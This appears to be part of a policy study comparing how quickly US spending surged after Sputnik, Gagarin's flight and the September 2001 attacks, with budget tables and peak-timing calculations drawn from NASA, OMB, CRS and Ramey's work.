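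## Sputnik, the Moon decision and NASA's budget

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957, and NASA's appropriations peaked a little over seven years later, a much longer delay than in either war. On May 25, 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to pay for landing an American on the Moon. Appropriations peaked 3.6 years after that request. The seven years could be one slow response to Sputnik, or they could include a second, faster response that began with Kennedy's request.

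### Three candidates for the peak year

NASA's budget peaked in FY1964, FY1965 or FY1966, depending on the series. The amounts below are in billions.

| Fiscal year | Appropriations, current dollars | Appropriations, FY1998 dollars | Appropriations, 2025 dollars | Outlays, current dollars | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 0.15 | 0.2% |
| 1960 | 0.52 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 0.40 | 0.4% |
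| 1961 | 0.96 | 4.5 | 14.9 | 0.74 | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 1.83 | 8.5 | 27.1 | 1.26 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 3.67 | 16.9 | 52.8 | 2.55 | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 5.10 | 23.2 | 70.1 | 4.17 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5.25 | 23.5 | 69.8 | 5.09 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5.18 | 22.8 | 64.9 | 5.93 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 4.97 | 21.4 | 59.4 | 5.43 | 3.5% |
| 1968 | 4.59 | 19.2 | 52.0 | 4.72 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 3.99 | 16.1 | 42.9 | 4.25 | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 3.75 | 14.4 | 37.6 | 3.75 | 1.9% |

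The current-dollar figures up to FY1968 come from the *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976). For the last two years, the appropriations come from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* and the outlays from OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*. The figures in FY1998 dollars come from OMB's table *Space Activities of the U.S. Government*. The figures in 2025 dollars and the shares come from the *Historical NASA Budget Dataset* maintained by The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group.

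NASA's appropriations peaked in FY1965 in current dollars, but the figures for FY1964, FY1965 and FY1966 are within 3 percent of one another, so small choices, such as which price index to use, can move the peak. Appropriations rose 2.9 percent between FY1964 and FY1965. OMB's factors imply that prices rose 1.4 percent over the same year, so real funding grew slightly. The Planetary Society uses an index that NASA designed for aerospace projects, which implies that prices rose 3.4 percent. By that index, real funding shrank slightly and had peaked in FY1964.

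Most of the difference between NASA's FY1964 and FY1965 totals comes from bookkeeping. The FY1965 total includes $72.5 million that Congress voted under authorization left over from FY1964. Counting that sum in FY1964 instead would leave the two totals only $5 million apart.

Outlays peaked in FY1966, a year after appropriations. So did NASA's share of federal spending, which follows outlays.

| Series | Peak year | Years from Sputnik | Years from Kennedy's request |
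|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriations, 2025 dollars | FY1964 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| Appropriations, current and FY1998 dollars | FY1965 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Outlays and share of federal spending | FY1966 | 8.2 | 4.6 |

FY1965 is the best single estimate of when NASA's appropriations peaked. Using a different budget series shifts the time to peak by a year in either direction, while counting from Sputnik instead of the Moon decision adds more than three and a half years.

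The trigger matters even more for the time to half the rise. NASA had no budget before Sputnik, but it grew out of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a research agency with a budget of about $100 million in 1958. Halfway is then

(0.1 + 5.25) ÷ 2 = $2.7 billion

Appropriations passed the halfway point in FY1963, 5.2 years after Sputnik but only 1.6 years after Kennedy's request. Using FY1961 as the starting level raises the halfway point to $3.1 billion but doesn't change the year.

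### What the government funded after Sputnik

President Dwight Eisenhower did not think Sputnik required a large new program. According to Popular Science's *NASA almost never came to be*, he knew from reconnaissance photographs that the Soviets were developing rockets that could launch a small satellite. He also believed he already had a reasonable space program, which Roger Launius, a former NASA chief historian quoted in the article, describes as rockets, ballistic missiles and a spy satellite. Launius says Eisenhower saw no need for a new bureaucracy.

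Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, chaired a subcommittee that met 20 times between November 1957 and January 1958 and then urged more spending on space and missiles. Eisenhower's approval rating fell to 49 percent in the months after Sputnik, from 79 percent a year earlier. In 1958 he and Congress created NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which studied advanced military technology. They also passed the National Defense Education Act, which strengthened science education and offered loans to students who excelled in mathematics, science or engineering.

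NASA's first appropriation, for $80 million, became law on August 27, 1958, 327 days after Sputnik. Eisenhower had sent Congress a bill to create the agency on April 14, signed the Space Act on July 29 and asked for $125 million the next day. The 327-day figure covers only the civilian program, and the military may have received new funds earlier.

NASA's first budget was also less new than it looks. Van Nimmen and colleagues trace the $331 million for FY1959 to three places:

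- $101 million was NACA's regular appropriation, which Eisenhower had requested in January 1958, before the Space Act was under consideration.
- $147 million was money transferred from the Defense Department, including $59 million from ARPA.
- $83 million was money that Congress voted directly to NASA.

So Congress voted only a quarter of the total directly to NASA. The response to Sputnik was somewhat larger, because ARPA was also created in 1958.

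Most of the early space money went to the military. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* lists $490 million for military space programs in FY1959 and $561 million in FY1960, compared with $261 million and $462 million for NASA's space work. (NASA's full budget was larger because it also paid for aeronautics.) NASA moved ahead in FY1961, with $926 million against the military's $814 million. Funding for all federal space programs grew from $0.8 billion in FY1959 to $1.8 billion in FY1961.

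Popular Science gives Johnson and his allies much of the credit for the 1958 measures, but the appropriations record suggests that they had less influence over NASA's budget. Congress voted 36 percent less than Eisenhower asked for in July 1958. It gave NASA 3 percent more than he requested for FY1960 and almost exactly what he requested for FY1961. Johnson did win an authorization for FY1961 that was $55 million above the request, but Congress did not use the extra authority until March 1961, when it appropriated $49 million that Eisenhower had requested just before leaving office.

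Eisenhower's restraint mainly limited what NASA could plan. The agency wanted to start work on projects to follow Mercury, its first human spaceflight program, but the Bureau of the Budget (now OMB) did not approve them, and NASA's FY1961 budget stayed under $1 billion. Some of that year's growth was only a transfer, because a $113 million budget amendment came mainly from NASA's takeover of the Army's Saturn rocket project.

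### A surge in one program, with defense spending flat

Sputnik also raised fears about Soviet missiles, but no large increase in defense spending followed. These are the totals in Coipuram, in billions of FY2005 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Defense budget authority | Change on the year before | Defense outlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 348.8 | +7.3% | 390.6 |
| 1958 | 335.8 | −3.7% | 380.9 |
| 1959 | 352.8 | +5.1% | 380.0 |
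| 1960 | 340.8 | −3.4% | 370.8 |
| 1961 | 344.5 | +1.1% | 369.9 |

Budget authority rose about 5 percent in FY1959, the first full fiscal year after Sputnik's launch, and then lost most of the gain. In FY1961 it was still slightly below its level in FY1957, the last fiscal year before the launch. Outlays fell every year. Congress added only $816 million to the $38.8 billion requested in the regular defense bill for FY1959. The following year it approved a total within $20 million of the request.

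After Sputnik, total defense spending rose only slightly, and the increase lasted a year. Money shifted within the defense budget instead. Funding for military space programs grew by two thirds between FY1959 and FY1961, while total defense budget authority was $45.1 billion in current dollars in both years.

The difference is largely one of scale. From FY1961 to FY1965, NASA's annual appropriations rose more than fivefold, an increase of $4.3 billion. The same proportional rise in defense spending would have cost about $200 billion a year, well above the $118 billion that the whole federal government spent in FY1965. A small program can grow several times over without forcing Congress to choose between it and everything else. NASA's growth is therefore good evidence of how fast a government can expand a new technology program, including one for AI, but poor evidence of how fast it can raise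 total spending, as the United States did after Pearl Harbor and the invasion of South Korea.

### Gagarin's flight and the second surge

Gagarin flew on April 12, 1961. Kennedy ordered a review of the space program eight days later, and on April 28 Johnson, now vice president, signed the first report on it. According to *Exploring the Unknown*, a collection of space policy documents, the report identified a Moon landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. Kennedy spoke to Congress on May 25, and a request for another $549 million for FY1962 followed the next day. It included $376 million for research and development and $143 million for construction.

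The request became law as part of NASA's regular appropriation on August 17. Congress gave the agency $1.67 billion, or 94 percent of the total it had asked for that year.

| Step | After Sputnik | After Gagarin's flight |
|---|---|---|
| President requests money | 299 days | 44 days |
| Appropriation becomes law | 327 days | 127 days |
| Extra money requested | $125 million | $549 million |

Congress took 28 days to act on the president's request in 1958, compared with 83 days in 1961. Nearly all of the delay after Sputnik came before Eisenhower asked for money. His administration spent part of that time designing an agency, which Kennedy's did not have to do.

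That head start is the main argument for counting from 1957. By 1961 NASA had taken over NACA's 8,000 employees, the Saturn project and the Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun, and it had written a plan for the coming decade. Kennedy could ask for a Moon landing because an agency existed that might do it. A second argument is that Gagarin's flight was another Soviet success in the same contest rather than a new kind of shock.

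NASA's growth rate also seems to support the earlier date. Appropriations grew 58 percent in FY1960, 84 percent in FY1961, 89 percent in FY1962 and 101 percent in FY1963. These percentages show no turning point in 1961, and a reader could reasonably conclude from them alone that Sputnik had started one long surge.

But Eisenhower had not planned for that growth to continue. In his last budget, in January 1961, he requested $1.11 billion for FY1962, only 15 percent more than NASA received for FY1961. Later additions had raised the FY1961 budget a fifth above the first request. A similar increase for FY1962 would have meant growth of just under 40 percent, still less than half the actual rate. The annual figures show a smooth doubling because two different policies happened to produce similar percentages.

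The amounts point the same way. NASA's appropriations eventually rose by $5.15 billion over NACA's budget.

- About $1.0 billion of the rise, or 20 percent, was in Eisenhower's last request.
- Kennedy added $0.13 billion, or 2 percent, in March 1961, before Gagarin flew.
- The other $4.0 billion, or 78 percent, came afterwards.

By this test Gagarin's flight resembles Pearl Harbor more than China's entry into the Korean War, because most of the buildup came after it.

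The March figure also helps to separate the effect of Gagarin's flight from the effect of a new president. Kennedy took office in January, and his first change to NASA's budget, in March, was an increase of 11 percent. His second, after the flight, was a further 44 percent. The difference suggests that the flight mattered but does not prove it, because Kennedy may still have been deciding what he wanted in his second month and might have expanded the program later anyway. According to *Exploring the Unknown*, NASA's prospects were highly uncertain when Eisenhower left office, and Kennedy resolved that uncertainty within a few months.

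Kennedy's speech is an awkward starting point because it was part of the government's response rather than an outside event. Counting from Gagarin's flight, 43 days earlier, avoids this problem and lengthens the time to peak spending only from 3.6 to 3.7 years.

NASA's budget rose slowly after Sputnik, even though the increase was small, and faster after Gagarin's flight. If the budget had levelled off at Eisenhower's last request, it would have taken 3.2 years to complete half of its rise. The response to Gagarin was about four times as large and reached its halfway point in half that time. The seven-year delay therefore mostly reflects the time before the United States decided on a large space program, rather than the time it then took to fund one. But counting from 1961 leaves out more than three years of preparation, just as counting from Pearl Harbor leaves out the rearmament of 1940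 and 1941.

### Why spending fell before the landing

Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on July 20, 1969, three weeks into FY1970. In current dollars, NASA's appropriation for that year was 29 percent below its peak, and its outlays were 37 percent below their peak.

Most of the cost of the landing came from preparing for it. NASA first had to build launch sites, laboratories and test stands, and its construction appropriation peaked at $776 million in FY1963 before falling to $36 million by FY1968. By then the agency had also committed $5.1 billion to developing the Saturn V rocket and $5.9 billion to the Apollo spacecraft. Research and development outlays peaked in FY1966, at $4.7 billion.

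Employment on NASA's programs followed a similar path, falling from about 411,000 people in 1965 to about 246,000 in 1968. More than nine in ten of those employed in 1965 worked for contractors. George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, wrote in his foreword to Van Nimmen and colleagues that the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 marked Apollo's shift from development and procurement to operations. Flying a rocket costs far less than designing it and building the factories and launch pads it needs. The same reasoning applies to Korean War procurement.

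The timetable probably widened the gap between peak spending and the Moon landing. If officials in 1961 hoped for a landing by 1966 or 1967, a spending peak in 1965 or 1966 would have come only a year or two before it. The later landing still met Kennedy's public deadline of the end of the decade, but the budget seems to have followed the more ambitious schedule. NASA's largest request in its first ten years, $5.7 billion for FY1964, went to Congress in early 1963, less than two years after Kennedy's speech. Congress cut it by $612 million, or 11 percent. Without that cut, appropriations would have peaked in FY1964 whichever unit is used.

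Congress also declined to pay for much of what NASA wanted to do after the Moon landing, including projects that could have replaced Apollo in its budget. It cut NASA's FY1968 request by 10 percent overall, but cut Apollo by only 2 percent. Apollo Applications, a plan to use the same hardware for other missions, lost 31 percent, and a proposed Mars program called Voyager received nothing.

The Planetary Society says NASA declined because it lost political support after the United States won the race to the Moon. That may explain the cuts of the 1970s, but appropriations had already fallen by about a quarter in FY1969, which ended three weeks before the landing.

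## The September 2001 attacks and the wars that followed

President George W. Bush signed the first emergency appropriation within seven days of al-Qaeda's attacks on September 11, 2001, faster than in any of the other three cases. Defense budget authority then kept rising until it peaked 6.6 years after the attacks in constant dollars and 8.6 years after in current dollars. Much of that delay comes from later government decisions, above all the invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

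### Emergency money within a week

Congress passed a $40 billion emergency act on September 14 and Bush signed it on September 18. The time to first money was therefore 7 days, compared with 54 after Pearl Harbor, 94 after the invasion of South Korea and 327 after Sputnik.

Congress probably moved so quickly because it left the details for later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations and Authorization for FY2002*, the president could distribute half of the money without another vote. Congress still had to allocate the other half, which it did in the regular defense act that Bush signed on January 10, 2002, 121 days after the attacks. The Defense Department received $14.0 billion from the first half, counted as FY2001 money, and $3.5 billion from the second, counted as FY2002 money. The rest went to other agencies for purposes such as rebuilding New York and preparing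 for bioterrorism.

The administration had already proposed a larger increase before the attacks. On June 27, eleven weeks earlier, it requested $343.5 billion for national defense in FY2002, 11 percent more than Congress had originally provided for FY2001. Congress eventually approved $343.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service counts $56 billion of added defense resources in Bush's first year, but only $17.5 billion of that, or 31 percent, was emergency money. The attacks may still have helped the rest pass. Over the summer, lawmakers had worried that higher defense spending would use up part of the Social Security surplus, but after September they focused on paying for counterterrorism.

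Bush also threatened to veto any bill that exceeded the $40 billion, and both houses rejected proposals to add more. The administration wanted $7.3 billion of the second $20 billion for defense, and Congress provided less than half that amount. Four months after the attacks, little in the budget suggested a buildup as large as the one that followed.

### Peak years from FY2008 to FY2011

These figures, in billions of dollars, cover only the Department of Defense, which separates war funding from its regular budget. The two do not add up exactly to total budget authority, which also includes disaster relief and some mandatory spending (money that permanent law provides without a yearly vote).

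| Fiscal year | Regular budget | War funding | Total authority, current dollars | Total authority, FY2025 dollars | Outlays, current dollars | Outlays, FY2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 287.4 | 22.9 | 319.4 | 585.8 | 291.0 | 534.2 |
| 2002 | 328.2 | 16.9 | 345.6 | 618.5 | 332.1 | 592.6 |
| 2003 | 364.9 | 72.5 | 437.8 | 757.9 | 387.3 | 676.1 |
| 2004 | 376.5 | 90.8 | 471.0 | 790.2 | 436.5 | 737.8 |
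| 2005 | 400.1 | 75.6 | 483.9 | 780.2 | 474.2 | 768.7 |
| 2006 | 410.6 | 115.8 | 536.5 | 837.2 | 499.3 | 781.8 |
| 2007 | 431.5 | 166.3 | 602.2 | 915.9 | 529.1 | 805.6 |
| 2008 | 479.0 | 186.9 | 673.5 | 995.9 | 594.6 | 875.5 |
| 2009 | 513.2 | 145.7 | 664.5 | 967.8 | 636.3 | 921.1 |
| 2010 | 527.9 | 162.4 | 695.7 | 990.5 | 666.7 | 947.0 |
| 2011 | 528.2 | 158.8 | 690.8 | 963.7 | 678.0 | 942.2 |
| 2012 | 530.4 | 115.1 | 655.4 | 899.4 | 650.9 | 888.8 |
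| 2013 | 495.5 | 82.0 | 585.4 | 790.2 | 607.8 | 816.5 |
| 2014 | 496.3 | 84.9 | 595.7 | 794.6 | 577.9 | 766.3 |

Budget authority peaked in FY2008 in constant dollars and in FY2010 in current dollars. Outlays peaked in FY2010 in constant dollars and in FY2011 in current dollars. National defense outlays as a share of GDP also peaked in FY2010, at 4.7 percent, up from 2.9 percent in FY2001.

The constant-dollar peak in FY2008 depends on the choice of price index, because authority in FY2010 was within 1 percent of the FY2008 level. The Pentagon's index implies that prices rose 3.9 percent between those two years, and any index showing a rise of less than 3.3 percent would move the peak to FY2010. The current-dollar peak in FY2010 holds only for this surge, because authority passed that figure in FY2019. In constant dollars, no later year in the department's tables reaches the FY2008 level.

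To find the time to half the rise, the emergency money has to come out of the FY2001 figure. That leaves an earlier level of $296.5 billion, so halfway to the current-dollar peak is

(296.5 + 695.7) ÷ 2 = $496.1 billion

Budget authority passed the halfway level in FY2006 in current dollars, 4.6 years after the attacks, but in FY2004 in constant dollars, 2.6 years after them. The two-year gap is surprising because the choice of unit hardly affected this measure in the other cases. Most of the gap comes from counting in FY2004 the $25 billion that Congress voted early for FY2005 war costs. Moving that sum to FY2005 puts the halfway point in FY2005 in both units, so 3.6 years is the better estimate.

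The earlier level is also somewhat uncertain. The department lists $22.9 billion of war funding for FY2001, while the Congressional Research Service counted $14.0 billion. The two sources are much closer on the year's total, so the department has probably reclassified some regular money as war funding. Subtracting the smaller sum would not change any of the halfway years.

### What drove the rise

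The table below breaks down the rise in funding from FY2001 to the FY2008 peak. Its figures are in FY2025 dollars, converted with the deflator for the department's total budget, and exclude mandatory spending and disaster relief.

| Part of the rise | Billions of FY2025 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| War funding at its FY2002 level, after the attacks | 30 | 7% |
| Further rise to the FY2003–FY2005 average, after the invasion of Iraq | 103 | 23% |
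| Further rise to FY2006, before the Iraq reinforcement | 47 | 11% |
| Further rise to FY2008, during the Iraq reinforcement | 96 | 21% |
| Growth in the regular budget | 171 | 38% |
| Total | 447 | 100% |

The rows divide the spending by date, which is only a rough guide to its cause. For example, some of the increase after March 2003 paid for operations in Afghanistan. Belasco (2014), in *The Cost of Iraq, Afghanistan, and Other Global War on Terror Operations*, put the total through FY2014, including diplomacy, aid and veterans' medical care, at $815 billion for Iraq and $686 billion for Afghanistan and other counterterrorism operations.

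Bush's 2007 troop surge in Iraq probably explains only part of the 21 percent increase beside it. Belasco calls the number of deployed troops the main factor in war costs, but if troops had driven this increase, most of it should have gone to pay and operations. Of the $71 billion in current dollars that Congress added to annual war funding between FY2006 and FY2008, $43 billion was for procurement and only $24 billion for personnel and operations. Some of the new equipment replaced what the wars had worn out or destroyed. The Pentagon also widened its definition of a war-related expense in 2006, and OMB narrowed it again in 2009. War funding for procurement fell from $65.9 billion in FY2008 to $34.6 billion in FY2009.

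The troop reinforcement in Afghanistan, which Bush began in 2008 and President Barack Obama expanded in 2009, came too late to affect the FY2008 peak in war funding. It kept spending high for longer, and war funding rose by $17 billion in FY2010, but the total stayed below its FY2008 level because troops were leaving Iraq at the same time.

The current-dollar peak in FY2010 came from growth in the regular budget. Annual war funding peaked in FY2008 and fell by $25 billion over the next two years, while the regular budget grew by $49 billion.

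Growth in the regular military budget is the hardest part of the increase to attribute to the attacks and the wars. Roughly a quarter of that growth to FY2008 came in the FY2002 budget, which the administration had requested before the attacks. Later growth may have supported the wars indirectly or paid for things the military would have bought anyway. Belasco notes that some analysts count part of it as a cost of war, but considers such estimates difficult to make and often doubtful.

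The share of the surge attributed to the attacks therefore depends mostly on whether the Iraq war counts as a consequence of them. The share is 7 percent if only the war funding of FY2002 is counted, and about 90 percent if both wars and all later growth in regular spending are included.

### Starting the clock in 2003 or 2007

The earlier cases suggest judging whether a later event deserves its own count by how much of the buildup was already in place when it happened. By FY2002, the last full fiscal year before the invasion of Iraq, funding had made 18 percent of its eventual rise. Including the regular FY2003 budget, which was also in force when the invasion began in March 2003, raises the figure to 28 percent. These shares are close to those at the time of Pearl Harbor and Gagarin's flight, when roughly a fifth of the eventual buildup was in place.

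The January 2007 reinforcement looks more like China's entry into the Korean War, because it enlarged a rise in funding that was already well under way. By FY2006, 63 percent of that rise had occurred.

| Series | Peak year | Years from the attacks | Years from the invasion of Iraq | Years from the 2007 reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget authority, FY2025 dollars | FY2008 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
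| Budget authority, current dollars | FY2010 | 8.6 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Outlays, FY2025 dollars | FY2010 | 8.6 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Outlays, current dollars | FY2011 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 4.2 |

Using the invasion as the trigger shortens every delay by about a year and a half. With FY2002 as the baseline and the $25 billion moved to FY2005, the time to reach half the rise falls to 2.0 years in constant dollars. The peak still comes at least five years after the invasion, much later than in Korea. Changing the trigger once does not make the buildup a fast surge, because the government kept making new commitments after 2003.

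The invasion is also an odd trigger because it was a choice by the American government rather than an outside shock. Kennedy's request for a Moon landing was also a choice, but it came just after Gagarin's flight. No comparable outside event came just before the decision to invade, and the obvious earlier shock is September 11.

The best argument for keeping the September 2001 attacks as the trigger is that they changed what American leaders were willing to do, and the government might not have invaded Iraq without them. The Pentagon budgeted for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq under the heading "Global War on Terror," although a budget heading is weak evidence of cause. On this view, a shock can lead to a series of commitments, and the spending on all of them should be attributed to the shock.

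The figure of 6.6 years or more is a fair estimate of how long spending might keep climbing after a shock. It is a poor guide to how quickly a government can fund something it has decided to do, because in 2001 the government had not decided on most of this spending.

### Paying for a war a few months at a time

War funding reached $187 billion in FY2008, though Congress never voted on a plan to spend that much. The regular defense budget left out most of the cost of the wars. Congress often added a "bridge fund" for the first months of the fiscal year, then passed a supplemental appropriation when that money ran low. It provided the FY2008 war funding in four separate laws. Each vote covered the next few months of a war already being fought, so in practice Congress was deciding whether to keep funding the troops. The following year's requests then started from the level spending had reached.

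Daggett (2006) found in *Military Operations* that $301 billion of the first $331 billion for military operations after the attacks, or 91 percent, came through supplemental appropriations or emergency sections of the regular defense acts. By the end of 2014, Congress had passed 24 laws that gave the Defense Department war funding, according to Belasco. Earlier editions of Belasco's report (2006, May 2009, September 2009, 2010 and 2011) show that total war funding for all agencies grew unevenly.

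| Approved by | Total since the attacks, billions | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of FY2006 | 437 | – |
| June 30, 2008 | 864 | 427 |
| June 24, 2009 | 944 | 80 |
| July 27, 2010 | 1,121 | 177 |
| March 2011 | 1,283 | 162 |

Congress approved almost as much in the 21 months to June 2008 as in the five years before. It added little the following year, partly because the June 2008 act had already funded several months of FY2009. Anyone following these votes one at a time would have struggled to tell whether annual spending was still rising.

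Earlier administrations moved war costs into the regular budget much sooner. In the Korean War, supplemental appropriations provided most of the first year's defense money but only $1.4 billion in the second year, by Daggett's count. After 2001, supplementals still funded a large part of the wars in FY2010. In the department's tables, each year's war funding from FY2011 to FY2018 comes from a single annual appropriations act.

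Paying for the wars through emergency funding probably made it easier for spending to grow. Regular budget requests come with detailed justification, and congressional committees examine them at length. Emergency requests needed less justification, received less scrutiny, and were exempt from the limits on the rest of the budget, which gave the Pentagon a reason to classify more purchases as war costs. The rise in procurement after the 2006 change in the definition of war costs fits this explanation.

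But supplementals cannot be the whole cause, because the Vietnam War also cost more than budgeted, and Congress paid for much of that war through regular bills. In January 1966 President Lyndon Johnson's administration requested $10.3 billion for the war in the regular FY1967 budget, assuming that the fighting might end by June 1967. When the fighting continued, Congress added $12.2 billion in a supplemental. A regular budget can also understate a war's cost if officials assume the war will be short. Emergency funding did not force costs upward after 2001 either, since annual war funding fell by more than half between FY2008 and FY2013, while it was still exempt from the budget limits.

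The lack of a fixed goal seems to matter more than the type of bill. Truman's planners had a target number of divisions and air wings in 1951, and NASA had to land an astronaut on the Moon by a set date. In both cases officials could estimate what the whole job required and ask for most of it early. In Iraq and Afghanistan the aim was to secure both countries, and nobody could know how many troops that would take or for how long. When the troops there were not enough, the president sent more and the estimate went up.

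War funding after 2001 partly followed both patterns. Procurement money rose steeply and then fell by half after FY2008, much as it did in Korea once Congress had paid for the expansion. Money for operations and maintenance, which covers recurring costs such as fuel, repairs and supplies, peaked later, in FY2011, at $110 billion. The number of American troops in Afghanistan peaked in May 2011.

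## What separates quick surges from slow ones

The lack of a fixed goal may explain why spending climbed for so long after 2001. But the four surges also differed in whether the country was at war, whether it had idle factories and whether officials had a plan ready. The table below compares the cases, with each rival trigger listed under the main one. Delays are in years unless marked otherwise, and the last column is the rise in outlays as a share of GDP.

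| Trigger | First money | Half the rise, authority | Half the rise, outlays | Peak authority | Peak outlays | Rise, points of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | 54 days | – | 1.1 | 2.1 at most | 3.1 | 32 |
| Rival: fall of France, 1940 | – | – | 2.5 | 3.5 at most | 4.5 | 36 |
| Invasion of South Korea, 1950 | 94 days | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Rival: China's entry, 1950 | – | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 9 |
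| Sputnik, 1957 (NASA only) | 327 days | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Rival: Gagarin's flight, 1961 | 127 days | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| September 2001 attacks | 7 days | 3.6 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 1.8 |
| Rival: invasion of Iraq, 2003 | – | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | – |

The GDP shares for the two older wars come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2002* (2002). NASA's shares are its outlays divided by that report's GDP figures. The last two rows use constant dollars. In current dollars, budget authority peaked two years later and outlays one year later.

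In every row, outlays peaked at least a year after authority and at least a year after passing the halfway point. The second gap was about two years or more everywhere except Korea. Outlays always took at least about two years to peak, even when Congress voted most of the money within months.

The speed of the first appropriation is a poor guide to how soon a surge will peak. Congress acted fastest in 2001, but that surge took 6.6 years to peak. Budget authority peaked in a year and a half after the invasion of South Korea, even though Congress had taken thirteen times as long to make the first appropriation as it did in 2001.

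The ranking of the cases is less secure. Counted from the main triggers, authority peaked within about two years in the two older wars and took more than six years in the other two cases. But the choice of trigger matters. NASA's authority peaked 3.7 years after Gagarin's flight, close to the World War II program's at most 3.5 years after the fall of France. The order of the two older wars is also unclear. Outlays got halfway to their peak sooner after Pearl Harbor but reached the peak sooner after the invasion of South Korea, and the second result depends on the unit. As a share of GDP, World War II outlays peaked in FY1944, 2.1 years after Pearl Harbor.

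The table also provides no evidence that larger surges take longer to peak. Measured from their main triggers, the two surges that took 9 and 32 points of GDP peaked soonest. A threat serious enough to justify spending that much probably also removes most of the reasons to wait.

### Five explanations

War doesn't always make spending rise quickly. American troops were fighting in Afghanistan within a month of the September 2001 attacks, yet defense budget authority took years to get halfway to its peak. NASA's budget got halfway within 1.7 years of Gagarin's flight, without a war. War may explain the size of a surge more than its speed, since the only rises above 2 percentage points of GDP in the table came in wars.

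Having a plan ready also seems to help. NASA had a ten-year plan when Kennedy asked for the Moon landing, while the agency had barely begun to exist when Eisenhower first asked for money in 1958. But spending rose quickly in the Korean War even though officials had not yet turned NSC-68 into programs with costs when North Korea invaded. Korea still fits the pattern if being ready only requires that senior officials have heard the case for spending more.

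Idle factories and workers made it easier to expand production in 1940, when about 15 percent of the American labor force was unemployed. But the Korean surge was just as quick, even though unemployment was only about 5 percent in mid-1950. Idle capacity didn't speed up the surge after 2001 either, since unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009, after defense budget authority had stopped growing in real terms. Spare capacity affects how soon a factory can deliver a tank, but Congress can vote the money for the tank with or without it.

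Korea and the Moon landing fit the idea that spending surges faster when there is an agreed goal or ceiling, because officials could request most of the money early. The Second World War is a counterexample, since spending surged quickly even though Roosevelt asked for money in installments without knowing the total cost. Perhaps the limits of American industry acted as a ceiling instead. Once every suitable factory had orders, the government could not buy much more even if Congress voted more money.

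The remaining explanation is that later shocks restart the climb, as Gagarin's flight did for NASA's budget and the invasion of Iraq did for defense spending. The Korean War also brought a second shock, when China entered, but budget authority still peaked in 1.5 years, possibly because China attacked only five months after North Korea did. Gagarin's flight came three and a half years after Sputnik.

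This explanation is somewhat circular, though. A surge peaks after the last event that enlarges it, so a surge with a late second shock is bound to look slow when measured from the first. The second shock explains why the total delay was long, but not why the government took as long as it did to respond to each shock.

None of the five explanations fits all four cases. Combining them does not solve the problem, because five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, and at least one combination will nearly always fit four cases. I would rank repeated shocks first and an early decision on the scale of the job second, but four cases are too few to establish either.

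### Shocks that led to no surge

The table includes only cases in which a surge followed, so its four cases offer some evidence of how long a surge takes once it begins, but not of how likely one is. All four come from a single country, and they are not independent, since many of the officials who planned for Korea had served through the Second World War.

This comparison omits shocks after which spending stayed flat or fell. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States sent a large force to the Gulf and won a war there in early 1991. Its regular defense budget authority nevertheless fell by 5.7 percent in real terms in FY1991 and by 4.9 percent in FY1992, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Cold War was ending, and the planned cuts went ahead. The Gulf war required about $50.5 billion of extra authority, but allied governments paid $48.4 billion of that in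 cash, leaving a net cost of $2.1 billion.

In August 1964 the United States reported attacks on its destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, off North Vietnam. Defense budget authority fell by 4.3 percent in real terms in FY1965, which had begun a month earlier. In February 1965 an attack on an American barracks in South Vietnam led President Johnson to order air strikes on the North, and budget authority rose by 16.5 percent in FY1966. Anyone who looked only at the second incident would overestimate how reliably an attack leads to a surge, even within the same conflict and under the same president.

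### Ramey's measure of military spending news

The economist Valerie Ramey (2011), in *Identifying Government Spending Shocks*, dates a shock by when informed people began to expect higher spending, whether or not the spending followed. She relied mainly on *Business Week*, supplemented by newspapers, because governments often published figures late and sometimes deliberately understated the cost of military action. The Gulf of Tonkin incident produced no forecasts of higher defense spending, so she dates the Vietnam buildup from February 1965.

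For each quarter from 1939 to 2008, Ramey estimated how much foreign political events had changed expected government spending over the following years. She discounted these changes to a present value and compared it with the previous quarter's GDP. Her estimates involve many judgment calls, and a quarter can contain more than one event. These are the figures for the quarters closest to the triggers discussed so far.

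| Quarter | Main event | Change in expected spending, billions | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940, second | Fall of France | 31.6 | 32% |
| 1941, fourth | Pearl Harbor | 97.0 | 75% |
| 1950, third | Invasion of South Korea | 179.4 | 63% |
| 1950, fourth | China's entry | 124.0 | 41% |
| 1957, fourth | Sputnik | 10.3 | 2.2% |
| 1961, second | Moon decision | 31.1 | 5.9% |
| 1990, fourth | Gulf crisis | 112.1 | 1.9% |
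| 2001, third | September 2001 attacks | 97.1 | 0.9% |

The Gulf crisis shows that the first weeks of a surge can be misleading. In Ramey's series, expected spending rose by $112.1 billion in the quarter of the crisis, twice as much relative to GDP as in the quarter of the September 2001 attacks. A year later, the series subtracts the same amount.

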